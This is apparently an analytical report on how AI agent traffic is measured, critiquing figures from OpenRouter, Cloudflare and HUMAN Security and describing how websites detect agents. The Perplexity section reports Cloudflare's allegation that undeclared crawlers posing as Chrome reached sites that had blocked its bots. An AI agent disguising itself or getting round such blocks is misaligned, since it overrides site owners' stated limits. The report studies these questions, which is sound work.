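Stein's percentages can't be used to divide up OpenRouter's tool calls. Coding agents usually have built-in tools for reading and editing files and running commands, and nobody downloads these as MCP servers. The leap-day fix might therefore not appear in Stein's data at all. The downloads do support a narrower finding, that developers who added public tools to their agents in early 2026 were much more likely than a year earlier to choose tools that can act.

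OpenRouter could show more directly whether agents on its platform are moving from reading to acting by publishing monthly totals for the few hundred most common tool names. A structured tool call includes the tool's name, and names such as "read_file" and "edit_file" are often clear enough to classify as reading or acting. These totals would not reveal anyone's prompts.

### How far one app can move the total

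By 2026 OpenRouter was publishing more about the programs that send it requests, including a chart of tool use by model and a list of the biggest apps in its *AI Model Rankings*. On 15 September 2026, the top ten apps on that list were all agents. Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, came first. It keeps running between conversations and can carry out scheduled jobs, so it uses some of its tokens when no user is present.

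The daily volumes of these apps can change quickly. Captain Jack Smith's *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* gives 26 May figures for two of them. The figures below for September and late November are from OpenRouter's own lists, which appear to give one-day totals.

| Billions of tokens a day | 26 May 2026 | 15 September 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
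| Hermes Agent | 629 | 1,610 | 1,750 |
| Claude Code | | 791 | 1,860 |
| Codex | | 297 | 838 |
| Kilo Code | | 483 | 762 |
| pi | | 305 | 593 |
| OpenClaw | 154 | 184 | 488 |

Hermes Agent used more tokens on that day in September than all of OpenRouter's customers used on a typical day in late November 2025. OpenRouter averaged about 19 trillion tokens a day in September, so Hermes accounted for roughly 8% of the platform's tokens and the top ten apps for just under a quarter.

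An app of that size could have supplied about half of the tool-call share in late 2025. In the example of the 100 tasks, 92% of the agent's tokens were in requests that ended in a tool call. If one app with the same pattern had 8% of OpenRouter's tokens, it would have supplied 7.4 of the 15 percentage points. If its maker had then moved to another platform, the tool-call share would have dropped from 15% to about 8%, even though the same agents were still doing the same work elsewhere. The account that caused the spike in May 2025 shows that this is a practical problem.

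The app lists also show that token counts are a poor measure of how many people use an app. On one day in late November, Janitor AI, a site for chatting with invented characters, used 31.7 billion tokens, and Claude Code used almost 60 times as many. Coding sessions are longer than chats, so Janitor AI could easily have had more users on OpenRouter that day.

The lists cover only apps that identify themselves through optional lines in their requests, and OpenRouter leaves out hidden and private apps. A company's internal agent may therefore use more tokens than any app in the table and not appear in it. Comparisons between apps are also rough, because one provider's model may divide the same page of code into more tokens than another's.

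Outsiders can now filter OpenRouter's public data by models' tool-calling activity and so follow tool use past the end of the study. The filter keeps rows with at least one tool call, but a row can combine many requests, so the result may include tokens from requests that didn't call a tool. Anyone extending the study's series should first check that the two methods give matching results for autumn 2025.

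A newer OpenRouter dataset is more promising. It groups certain agents' requests into sessions and gives the median cost of a session by agent, model and number of turns. A session is much closer to a task than a token or a request is. In the invented example, a count of sessions would show 99 short ones and one long one, however long the agent's prompts were. If OpenRouter published the number of sessions of each length every month, outsiders could see whether agents were taking on more tasks or using more text for each one.

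## Cloudflare's finding that bots request more web pages than people

On 3 June 2026 Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote on X that bot traffic had passed human traffic online "for the first time in the Internet's history". He had expected this to happen in 2027 and attributed the early crossover to the growth of agentic traffic. Tom's Hardware reported that bots made 57.5% of requests and people 42.5% (*‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments*).

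Cloudflare is well placed to count web requests from bots and people. More than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a July 2026 company report by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. Unlike OpenRouter, Cloudflare sees any agent that fetches a page from a customer's site.

But Prince's percentage covers every kind of automated program, and most of them have little to do with agents. Cloudflare's figures also show that bots were already requesting more web pages than people in 2025, long before June 2026.

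### How Cloudflare tells bots from people

Cloudflare gives each request a bot score from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means the company is quite certain that a program sent the request, and 99 means it is quite certain that a person did, as Cloudflare's *Bot scores* (2026) explains. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* explains that Cloudflare Radar, the company's public statistics site, labels requests with scores below 30 "likely automated" and those with scores of 30 or higher "likely human".

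A request that scores 29 therefore counts as much towards the bot share as one that scores 1. Suppose that of 100 requests, 50 score 5, 10 score 28 and 40 score 90. Radar would report 60% bots, but if the cutoff were 25, it would report 50% for the same requests. The scores can also be wrong. An agent that operates a real browser may pass for a person, and a person with an unusual browser may look like a program. Radar publishes only totals, so outsiders can't check how often either error happens.

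The 57.5% covers only requests for HTML, the format of web pages. Cloudflare's *Glossary* explains that leaving out images, scripts, fonts and API calls brings the chart closer to what people think of as web traffic. This is sensible because when a person opens a news article, her browser might request one page and 40 images and scripts, while a crawler may request only the page. Counting all requests would record 41 for the person and one for the crawler, even though each visited one page.

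Across all types of content, people were still well ahead. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Radar's data, gives bots 34.8% of all requests in June 2026. Together, the two June figures imply that people's traffic included about two and a half times as many requests for every page as bots' traffic did:

(65.2 ÷ 42.5) ÷ (34.8 ÷ 57.5) ≈ 2.5

Some reports omitted that Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML pages. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* gave 57.5% as bots' share of all HTTP requests. FlowingData's *Bot traffic surpasses human traffic* (2026) compared bots' new majority with a 30% share nine months before and raised the possibility of 90% the next year. The 30% was Cloudflare's figure for all requests, which FlowingData had reported earlier in *Bots account for almost a third of web traffic*. On that measure, bots'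 share rose by about 5 percentage points in the nine months, rather than the 27 that the comparison implies.

The mistake was easy to make because Radar had changed. Its bot and human shares still covered all content types in December 2025, when *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) came out. Cloudflare (2026) added a content filter to the chart on 20 May, two weeks before Prince's post, and the chart now shows HTML by default.

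Some requests also fail to deliver the page. TechnologyChecker reports that 35.8% of crawler requests in the second quarter of 2026 returned the type of error code that covers refusals and missing pages, up from 10.2% a year earlier. Radar's definition of the bot share doesn't mention excluding these requests. If a refusal arrives as an HTML page, a program that fails four times to get a page may add four requests to the bots' total.

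### "For the first time"

Belson's review divides page requests into four groups. Googlebot has its own group because Google uses it for both search indexing and AI training. The table adds averages for people and non-AI bots from PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. The figures for other AI bots in the first and third columns are the remainder after subtracting the other groups.

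| Share of page requests | Start of 2025 | 2025 average | 2 December 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 43.5% | 47% | 42.5% |
| Non-AI bots | 50% | 47.9% | 44% | |
| Googlebot | just under 2.5% | 4.5% | about 5% | |
| Other AI bots | about 4.5% | 4.2% | about 4% | |
| All bots | 57% | 56.5% | 53% | 57.5% |

Bots made about 57% of page requests at the start of 2025. Seventeen months later, Prince announced almost exactly the same share as a first. Non-AI bots alone requested more pages than people did at the start of 2025.

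The lead was larger still in the first days of June 2025, when non-AI bots were as much as 25 percentage points ahead of people. The two groups together can't exceed 100%, so people made at most 37.5% of page requests at that point and bots made at least 62.5%. Bots therefore had a bigger share a year before Prince's post than the share he reported.

People's share of page requests rose in the autumn. From 11 September they sometimes made more requests than non-AI bots, and on some days they may have made more than all bots combined. If so, bots regained an earlier lead when they overtook people in 2026. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) reports that Prince said the change happened in the last few months. It also puts bots' share at around 56% at the time of writing and as much as 62% within the previous week, a six-point difference that is larger than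 the whole rise since 2 December.

Prince's post was not the first announcement. Weiss (2026), in *The Great Divergence*, had already reported in March that bots made more than half of page requests, and had also called it a first in the web's history. That piece carries Cloudflare Radar's name but is not on the company's own website. It also describes robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers where they may go on a site, as 47 years old, although the convention dates from 1994. Its figures are safest where another source agrees with them. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) puts the original crossover much earlier, saying that search crawlers and site-monitoring tools overtook people more than a decade ago.

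The figures for 2025 and 2026 may not be fully comparable. Belson describes the split between people and bots without mentioning the cut-off at 30, and a different rule could move several percentage points from one side to the other. Even if the rules did differ, Cloudflare would need a long series that uses the 2026 rule throughout and shows people ahead until 2026 to support the words "first time".

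Prince's forecast may explain part of the confusion. PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026) reports that he told the SXSW festival in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027. Bots had already overtaken people in page requests by March. They made 30.7% of all requests that month, so 2027 would have been a bold forecast for all requests.

Bots' share can also rise because people visit fewer pages. A 17% fall in people's page requests between December and June would have lifted bots' share from 53% to 57.5% even if the number of bot requests had stayed the same. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. Human traffic probably didn't fall across the web as a whole, since Belson found that total traffic excluding bots grew by 19% during 2025.

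### From "automated" to "agentic"

Prince's post moved from agentic traffic to bots in a single sentence. SiliconANGLE then wrote that "agentic bots" accounted for 57.4% of all web traffic, although the figure covered all bots and only requests for HTML pages. A month later, in Cloudflare's own report, Weiss and colleagues also conflated agents with bots. They wrote that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold" and cited as evidence that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

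Only some non-human traffic comes from agents. It also includes search crawlers, programs that check whether a site is still running, spam, price scrapers and attempts to log in with stolen passwords.

Cloudflare can confidently identify some of these bots, which it calls verified, because their operators prove where the requests come from with a cryptographic signature or known network addresses. In 2025 search engine crawlers sent 40% of verified bots' requests, AI crawlers 20% and search-optimisation tools 13%, according to Belson. By June 2026 AI bots of all kinds had overtaken search crawlers, with 33.8% of bot traffic compared with 26.8%, according to TechnologyChecker.

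Googlebot's share of requests gives a rough estimate of how much bot traffic is unverified. In 2025 Googlebot made a little over 28% of verified bots' requests and 4.5% of all page requests. If it also made 28% of verified bots' page requests, verified bots together made about 4.5 ÷ 0.28 = 16% of all page requests. All bots made 56.5%, so about 40 percentage points came from programs that Cloudflare had not verified. This estimate could be far off, because the 28% covers requests for all content types. Unverified programs still probably made the largest part of bots' page requests, and nobody outside Cloudflare can tell how many of those programs were agents.

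Weiss puts agents, strictly defined as bots that browse, fill in forms and carry out tasks, at 0.16% of verified bots' traffic in the first quarter of 2026.

Country figures are also a poor guide to where people use agents. TechnologyChecker found that bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% of requests from Mexico in one week of June 2026. Singapore has many data centres, and requests from a program running in one count as Singaporean traffic even if the program's user lives in Mexico.

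### Training as 52%, 80% or 89% of AI crawling

Cloudflare (2025) also divides AI bots' requests by purpose into training, search, and user action. User action means that a bot opens a page because a user asked for something.

In the summer of 2025 the company put training at nearly 80% of AI crawling. Weiss and colleagues put it at 52% in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. A reader who lined these up would conclude that training had soared within months and then collapsed. Most of the difference comes from the denominator. The 52% is a share of a total that includes mixed-purpose crawlers such as Googlebot, which made up just over 36% of it. Without them, training's share in June 2026 was

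52 ÷ (100 − 36) = 81%.

Weiss arrived at a third figure, 89.3% for the first quarter of 2026, by adding mixed-purpose crawling (44.7%) to training (44.6%).

Training's share of crawling also depends on how much Googlebot crawls, because the total includes Googlebot. Googlebot's 2025 peak came in late April, at 11% of page requests, which lowered the share of every other kind of crawling that spring. Part of training's rise from 22% to 52% therefore came from Googlebot slowing down.

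Cloudflare has also changed how it labels past crawling. TechnologyChecker downloaded the figures for August 2026 twice. Between the two downloads, the share labelled as training rose from 40.15% to 48.25% and the share labelled as search fell by the same amount, because Cloudflare had moved some crawling from search to training.

PPC Land's article on bot traffic by country confuses percentages of two different totals. PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4% of page requests, with training crawlers at 50.6% "of the total" and search crawlers at 10.7%. The last two add up to 61.3%, more than the figure for all bots, so they must be shares of AI crawling.

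### Pages fetched for a user

User-action requests are the part of Cloudflare's data closest to agentic use. In the review's summary, Belson reports that they grew by more than 15 times in 2025. The detailed section gives the figure as more than 21 times, and the review does not explain the difference.

User-action crawling grew from a very small base. At its peak in 2025, training crawling was 32 times as large. AI bots of all kinds averaged 4.2% of page requests that year. If nearly 80% of those requests were for training, search and user actions together made up less than 1% of page requests. A small base also helps explain the 7,851% rise in agent traffic that HUMAN Security, a bot-detection company, has reported.

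Most of the growth came from ChatGPT-User. From mid-February 2025 its requests followed a clear weekly pattern, and they dropped between June and August. Belson suggests that people were using ChatGPT at school and at work, then went on holiday. The summer dip is good evidence that much of this traffic came from people typing questions, because agents running on a schedule would have been less affected by school holidays.

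A pupil who asks ChatGPT when a treaty took effect may cause it to open three pages before answering. The leap-day agent opened only one page during a whole bug fix, so the pupil's question would generate three times as many page requests.

Requests can also multiply without any change in what people do. SiliconANGLE gives the example of a shopper who visits four or five websites before buying shoes, and says a chatbot given the same task might search up to 5,000. The 5,000 figure looks high and has no source, but a chatbot that did this for one customer would make as many visits as 1,000 people shopping for themselves.

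Cloudflare's newer labels don't separate a one-page look-up from a two-hour task either. Since July 2026 it has sorted AI traffic into search, training and agents, and ITdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots* names ChatGPT-User as an example of an agent. Cloudflare uses the term "Personal Agents" for bots that fetch information or browse at a person's request. In November, according to Releasebot's *Analytics Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it began marking bots in Radar's directory that act for a person, and bots whose operators use a page once to answer a request instead of keeping it. These labels make it easier to leave crawlers out of a count.

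Radar's figures for 2026 conflict on how large this traffic has become. In the breakdown by purpose, user actions made up only 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter. But in Radar's ranking of individual verified bots, Claude-User sent 5.7% of all verified bots' requests in September. If AI bots still sent about a third of verified bots' requests, Claude-User alone sent about a sixth of AI bots' requests, more than four times the share that the breakdown by purpose gives to all user actions. Cloudflare may have left Claude-User out of that breakdown or put it under another purpose.

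The gap matters because Claude-User's traffic includes pages fetched by Claude Code, so some of it is real agent work. It is hard to tell when this traffic grew. TechnologyChecker found that Claude-User made less than 3.2% of verified bots' requests in May 2026 and 10.8% in June, but suspects that Cloudflare had only just begun to verify it.

flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a hostile blog post, argues that Prince's explanation must be wrong because agents are the smallest category in Cloudflare's own data. The breakdown by purpose supports this, but the ranking of individual bots makes Prince's explanation more plausible, at least for the recent rise. In June, Claude-User sent about four-fifths as many requests as Googlebot. If Googlebot still made 5% of page requests, as it had at the end of 2025, then Claude-User made about 4%. Bots' share had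 risen by 4.5 points since 2 December, so requests on behalf of users could account for most of the increase, provided that Claude-User had been small in December. They would still be a small part of the 57.5%.

### Other firms' counts

Several other companies publish figures for bots' share of web traffic. Thales, which owns the security firm Imperva, put it at 53% of all traffic in 2025. Known Agents attributes 35% of visits across 5,000 websites to bots. 51Degrees, which sells software for identifying devices, puts the share for AI bots alone at 13%.

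These three figures and Cloudflare's 57.5% cover different websites or kinds of bot, so their average of about 40% isn't meaningful. Imperva's customers pay it to defend login pages, checkouts and other targets that attract automated abuse. Known Agents counts a different and much smaller group of websites. The 51Degrees figure leaves out most kinds of bot, and its list of AI bots may be wider or narrower than Cloudflare's. The choice of list matters, since adding Googlebot would have doubled Belson's 4.2%.

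Bots' measured share of web traffic depends as much on the unit counted as on the sample. If a crawler reads 500 pages of a website in one session while 100 people read two pages each, the crawler makes 71% of the page requests. A firm that counted each session as one visit would report that bots made 1% of visits.

Known Agents' 35% is almost the same as bots' share of all requests on Radar in June 2026, but the match may be a coincidence. Known Agents' figure is a share of visits to 5,000 sites, while Radar's is a share of requests for every page, image and script on Cloudflare's network.

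Comparing each series with its own past is safer. Imperva's figure rose by two points in a year, from 51% in 2024. Radar's bot share of all requests rose by more than five points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Neither firm's figures show how much of the increase came from agents.

### What Cloudflare sells

Cloudflare earns money from site owners who worry about bots. In July 2026 it gave customers of its enterprise bot-management service a searchable directory of bots and a dashboard showing the value that each crawler sends back to them. Cloudflare's *More visibility into bot traffic with BotBase and Attribution Business Insights* (2026) describes both. The company is also preparing a service that will let site owners charge for access to pages and data. Cloudflare's *Bot vs. Human*, the Radar page with the crossover chart, includes an invitation to join the waiting list for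 that service. The report by Weiss and colleagues drew partly on a presentation to investors.

Cloudflare's commercial interests help to explain why Prince, its chief executive, announced the larger of two available figures and linked it to agents. They are also a reason to prefer Radar's published data to Cloudflare executives' descriptions of it. Flyingpenguin calls Prince's post a lie told to increase sales. That goes too far, because anyone could switch Radar's chart to all traffic and see that people accounted for about two thirds of it. SiliconANGLE also quotes Prince calling the data "a bit messy".

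Cloudflare also affects the traffic it counts. ITdaily reports that from 15 September 2026 Cloudflare blocked training and agent bots by default on pages with advertisements. Some operators may respond by sending fewer requests, and others by retrying or disguising their programs as people. A change in the bot share after that date could therefore reflect the new rule, a change in demand, or both.

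Bots made 35.5% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33.2% in the second and 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker. The provisional figure for September was 36.2%. The share jumped by about two percentage points on 24 September and was near 39.7% on 1 October. The jump happened on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, so TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed how it classifies requests.

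These figures are all shares of total requests, a measure on which people are still ahead of bots. Bots gained 6.6 percentage points between January and September. At that pace they would reach half of all requests in early 2028, or in autumn 2027 if the jump in late September was real, which would make Prince's original forecast about right.

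## HUMAN Security's count of agent traffic, and the agents websites cannot recognise

Cloudflare's figures mix agents with many other kinds of program. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), published in March, counts agents separately and reports that their traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025.

HUMAN sells bot detection to retailers, airlines, publishers and other businesses. In 2025 it analysed more than a quadrillion (a million billion) interactions with its customers' sites, by both people and programs. The glossary doesn't define an interaction, so the report's percentages aren't directly comparable with Cloudflare's shares of page requests.

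The company defines "AI-driven traffic" as traffic from programs that work for AI systems, excluding ordinary search crawlers. It divides this into training crawlers, "AI scrapers" and "agentic AI". The scrapers fetch specific, current information, such as a price that a chatbot needs for an answer. Agentic AI moves through a site, fills in forms and makes transactions. This category includes agents such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas.

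AI-driven traffic as a whole grew by 187% from January to December, but by 261% from January to its peak in October.

Agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December. Over the whole year, training crawlers made up 67.5% and scrapers 31.9%, which leaves about 0.6% for agents. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), a news summary of the study, combines the December figure for agents with the annual figures for the other two groups, so its three shares add up to more than 101%.

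The 1.7% and 0.6% are shares of AI-driven traffic, not of all web traffic. HUMAN doesn't publish how much of its customers' traffic is AI-driven, but Cloudflare's data allow a rough guess. On Cloudflare's network, AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2% of page requests in 2025. If AI-driven traffic was equally common on the sites of HUMAN's customers, agents accounted for about 0.07% of their traffic in December (1.7% × 4.2%), or about one interaction in 1,400.

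### A rise of 7,851% from almost nothing

A rise of 100% doubles a quantity, so a rise of 7,851% multiplies it by 79.5. Of every million AI-driven interactions in 2025, about 6,000 came from agents. Dividing by 79.5 gives about 75 for 2024.

The growth rates in the report also cover different periods. Agent traffic grew 7,851% from all of 2024 to all of 2025, while scraper traffic grew 597% and training crawler traffic grew 136% from January to December 2025. Combining each growth rate with the group's share of traffic puts all three on the same scale.

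| AI-driven traffic (total for January 2025 = 100) | January | December | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 122 |
| AI scrapers | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Agents | close to 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 287 | 187 |

Agents had by far the most dramatic growth rate and supplied less than 3% of the year's increase.

In a chart of individual programs, Comet had 0.4% of AI-driven traffic in 2025 and ChatGPT Agent had 0.2%, so these two products probably made up nearly all of the agentic group. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for users, had 31.8%, almost exactly the share of all scrapers combined. HUMAN's scraper category is therefore close to what Cloudflare calls user action.

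The same chart casts doubt on the label "training crawlers". The crawlers that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic use for training total only 44.5% of AI-driven traffic. To reach 67.5%, HUMAN must have counted other programs too, most likely including OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, which made up 19.5% of the traffic.

Comet's share may include ordinary browsing, because Comet is a complete web browser and its agent is optional. HUMAN describes its category as traffic from "AI agents and agentic browsers" and doesn't explain whether it removes the pages that people open themselves. If it doesn't, up to two-thirds of the agentic traffic could be ordinary browsing.

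### What a product launch does to the growth rate

Perplexity released Comet and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, so neither product contributed to the 2024 total. HUMAN Security cautions that the 2024 base was very low and links the steep growth in the second half of 2025 to new products.

The launch of a single agent can account for a large rise in agent traffic. Suppose that the only agent on the market makes 230 visits in 2024 and 230 in 2025. On 1 July 2025 a company launches a second agent, which makes 100 visits a day from its first day and 18,400 by the end of the year. Agent traffic has then grown by 8,000% from 2024 to 2025, although nobody has used the first agent more than before and the second agent's daily visits have not increased.

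In 2026 the second agent runs for the full year and makes 36,500 visits, still 100 a day. Agent traffic rises 97%, again without any change in daily use. The effect is larger for products that launch late in the year. PPC Land dates the launch of ChatGPT Atlas to 21 October 2025, which gave it 72 days of traffic that year. At a constant daily rate, its traffic would increase fivefold in 2026.

Growth rates also fall quickly once the base is no longer tiny. If agent traffic grows by the same absolute amount in 2026 as it did in 2025, the reported growth rate will drop to 99%, which a reader could easily mistake for a collapse in demand.

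The growth reflects real early adoption of newly launched products. But the percentage is high mostly because there was little agent traffic in 2024, so it can't be used to predict how fast agents will spread. Monthly volumes for each product would be much more informative, because they would show whether use kept growing after launch.

### Shops, media sites and travel companies

Retail, media and travel sites received more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic and 94.3% of the agent traffic that HUMAN recorded. This is weak evidence that agents prefer such sites, because HUMAN's customers are concentrated in industries with a lot of online fraud. The company doesn't publish how its customers' total traffic divides among industries. If retail, media and travel also received 95% of human visits to its customers' sites, their share of AI-driven traffic would not indicate a preference.

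Comparing the groups with each other is safer, because they visited the same customers. Technology and software companies received 4.1% of agent traffic but 1.1% of training-crawler traffic. HUMAN Security suggests the difference arose because people were using agents to evaluate products and sign up for trials, though its figures can't confirm this.

The choice of customers also affects the measured growth. The study covers a subset of HUMAN's customers, and the company doesn't say whether it followed the same ones in 2024 and 2025. If a large retailer was added to the study in 2025, its agent traffic would count as growth even if agents had already been visiting its site for a year.

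A sample like this captures shopping agents much better than coding agents. HUMAN would see the leap-day agent's single page request only if the documentation site were a customer, and even then would probably classify it as scraping.

In 2025, 77% of the agent traffic HUMAN counted went to product and search pages, 8.8% to account pages, 5% to login pages and 2.3% to checkout pages. The company takes the checkout traffic as evidence that agents complete purchases without direct human involvement.

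An agent can visit a checkout page without buying anything. It may fill the basket and leave its user to place the order, or it may fail and try again. HUMAN's researchers describe a fraudster whose agent tried to add a payment card 11 times and to pay six times in two sessions. Such a case adds many checkout interactions and perhaps no sale. The share is also very small, since 2.3% of 0.6% is about one in every 7,000 AI-driven interactions.

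### How a website recognises an agent

HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises. The company classifies AI traffic by declared identity, behaviour and other characteristics. Websites and the firms that protect them have four main ways to recognise an agent.

The simplest way to recognise an agent is by the name it gives itself, which a site can find in its logs within seconds. But HUMAN found that a significant portion of the requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else, although its report gives no percentage. Counts based on names alone can therefore be too high as well as too low.

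Some companies also publish the network addresses that their programs use, so a site can check whether a request labelled as OpenAI's comes from one of OpenAI's addresses. This works for agents that run in a company's data centre, but not for an agent in a browser on someone's laptop, because its requests come from that person's home or office connection.

A signed request is stronger proof of an agent's identity than a name, which anyone can copy. The agent's maker creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs part of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, works this way, and several bot-detection companies have begun to support it.

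The fourth method is to watch how a visitor behaves. A script on the page records typing, scrolling and mouse movements, and a classifier compares them with those of visitors known to be people or programs. Sites often combine this with technical details of the browser, such as its screen size and fonts.

| Method | Does it depend on the agent's maker? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Yes | Other programs can use the name |
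| Published network addresses | Yes | Misses agents on users' own computers |
| Signed requests | Yes | An unsigned request could come from anyone |
| Behaviour and browser details | No | Errors in both directions |

Three of the four methods work only if the agent's maker cooperates. *FP-Agent* reports that, as of spring 2026, the makers of Atlas, Comet and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, had not adopted signed requests. Even a maker that has adopted them can choose which requests to sign.

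A signature also identifies only the agent's maker, so even if every agent signed its requests, outsiders could count agent visits but not measure how autonomous the agents were.

### How well behaviour gives agents away

Several research teams tested the fourth method in 2026. For *FP-Agent*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. Seven browser agents completed about 1,000 sessions each, and 56 students provided another 546. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest.

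They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser details alone, mostly because some of the agents ran in identical browsers. It scored 0.9994 using behaviour alone and 1 using both.

The classifier did worse on a task that was not in its training data, scoring between 0.63 and 0.80 with behaviour alone and between 0.93 and 0.97 with the combination. Some of these errors would not distort a count of agents, because the score also falls when the classifier mistakes one agent for another.

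*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) added details of the network connection. Six agent systems, a group of people and three conventional crawlers visited the team's website, and a simple classifier with four features identified every one correctly. Its F1 score was just above 0.6 when it had only the first three requests, and many real visits are about that short.

These tests all used classifiers trained to recognise agents, but most websites have older detectors that sort visitors into only two categories, people and bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained four detectors of this type and tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three labelled between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human, and the fourth labelled them all as bots. When the team added a third category for agents, the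 errors disappeared.

Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a detector with two categories has a structural blind spot. But their fourth detector shows that two categories can be enough to keep agents out of the human count, although they can't separate agents from other bots. The human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, whereas the agent filled in forms, read pages and scrolled, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell those activities apart. The team also tested only one agent, so the 30% to 39% shouldn't be applied to agents in general.

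Near-perfect scores in a laboratory don't guarantee an accurate count on the open web, where agents are rare. Suppose one visit in 1,000 comes from an agent, and a detector catches every agent but mistakes 1% of people for agents. In 1,000 visits, it will report about 11 agents, about ten of which will be people.

The tests are too small to rule out an error rate of 1%. The test set for *FP-Agent* contained about 109 of the 546 human sessions. A classifier that makes no mistakes in 109 sessions could still have a true error rate of almost 3%. Measuring an error rate of one in 1,000 would take many thousands of sessions from a more varied group than undergraduates.

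The Davis researchers also tested their seven agents against the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free plan. The controls fully blocked only Manus, an agent owned by Meta, probably because it identifies itself. The other six completed their tasks, which suggests that the free controls depend heavily on agents identifying themselves. The test doesn't establish whether Cloudflare's public statistics count those six as people, because the statistics use the company's bot score, which the test did not report.

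For three of the six agents, Cloudflare blocked some requests without stopping the agent. For example, while Claude's agent worked in a local browser, Cloudflare blocked requests from ClaudeBot, which came from Anthropic's servers. A traffic count could record such a session as a few visits by a training crawler and a longer visit by a person.

### Cloudflare's charge against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare and Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, publicly disagreed about who had sent several million requests a day. Cloudflare wrote in a blog post on 4 August that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared ones. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawlers and another 3 to 6 million from undeclared ones that used the name of an ordinary Chrome browser.

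Cloudflare supported the charge with a test on new websites that no search engine had listed and whose robots.txt files told all bots to stay away. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare reported that ChatGPT stopped when it met the same restrictions. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with fetching a page for a user. It also denied that most of the traffic was its own, saying Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase.

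| Requests a day | Cloudflare | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared requests from Perplexity | 3 to 6 million | Fewer than 45,000, through Browserbase |
| As a share of all Perplexity's requests | 11% to 23% | About 0.2% at most |

The second row uses Cloudflare's figure for declared traffic in both columns.

Cloudflare's test is good evidence that Perplexity opened pages whose owners had told bots to stay away. It can't show that Perplexity was crawling, because Cloudflare's staff typed in questions, and Perplexity defines a user-driven fetch as opening a page in response to a question. The test also didn't measure the volume of traffic. Cloudflare estimated that from patterns in its traffic, and outsiders would need logs from Cloudflare, Perplexity or Browserbase to check the estimate.

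Site owners may reasonably object to both kinds of visit, but the distinction matters for counting agents because only user-driven fetches would reflect how much people used the service.

Cloudflare added that its system had scored all the undeclared traffic it observed as automated. These requests would therefore have raised the bot share in its public statistics, whoever sent them. The dispute affects how much of that bot traffic can be attributed to AI companies, and to which ones.

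### Amazon's lawsuit over Comet

Comet is harder to count than a cloud service because it runs on the user's computer. Amazon sued Perplexity over it in November 2025. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* explains that Amazon alleged, under federal and Californian computer-crime laws, that Comet had accessed its site without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

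The Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned that order on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The judges had to decide who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet's agent shops there, and their answer depended on how the agent works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. The user asks for an item, and the browser on their computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. The browser then makes the next request to Amazon.

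The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon and that the agent is her tool. It accepted that Perplexity's servers do not contact Amazon's directly, so a purchase by Comet's agent reaches Amazon from the same computer and connection as one the user makes herself.

The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the federal hacking law and left other claims open, as WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) points out. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

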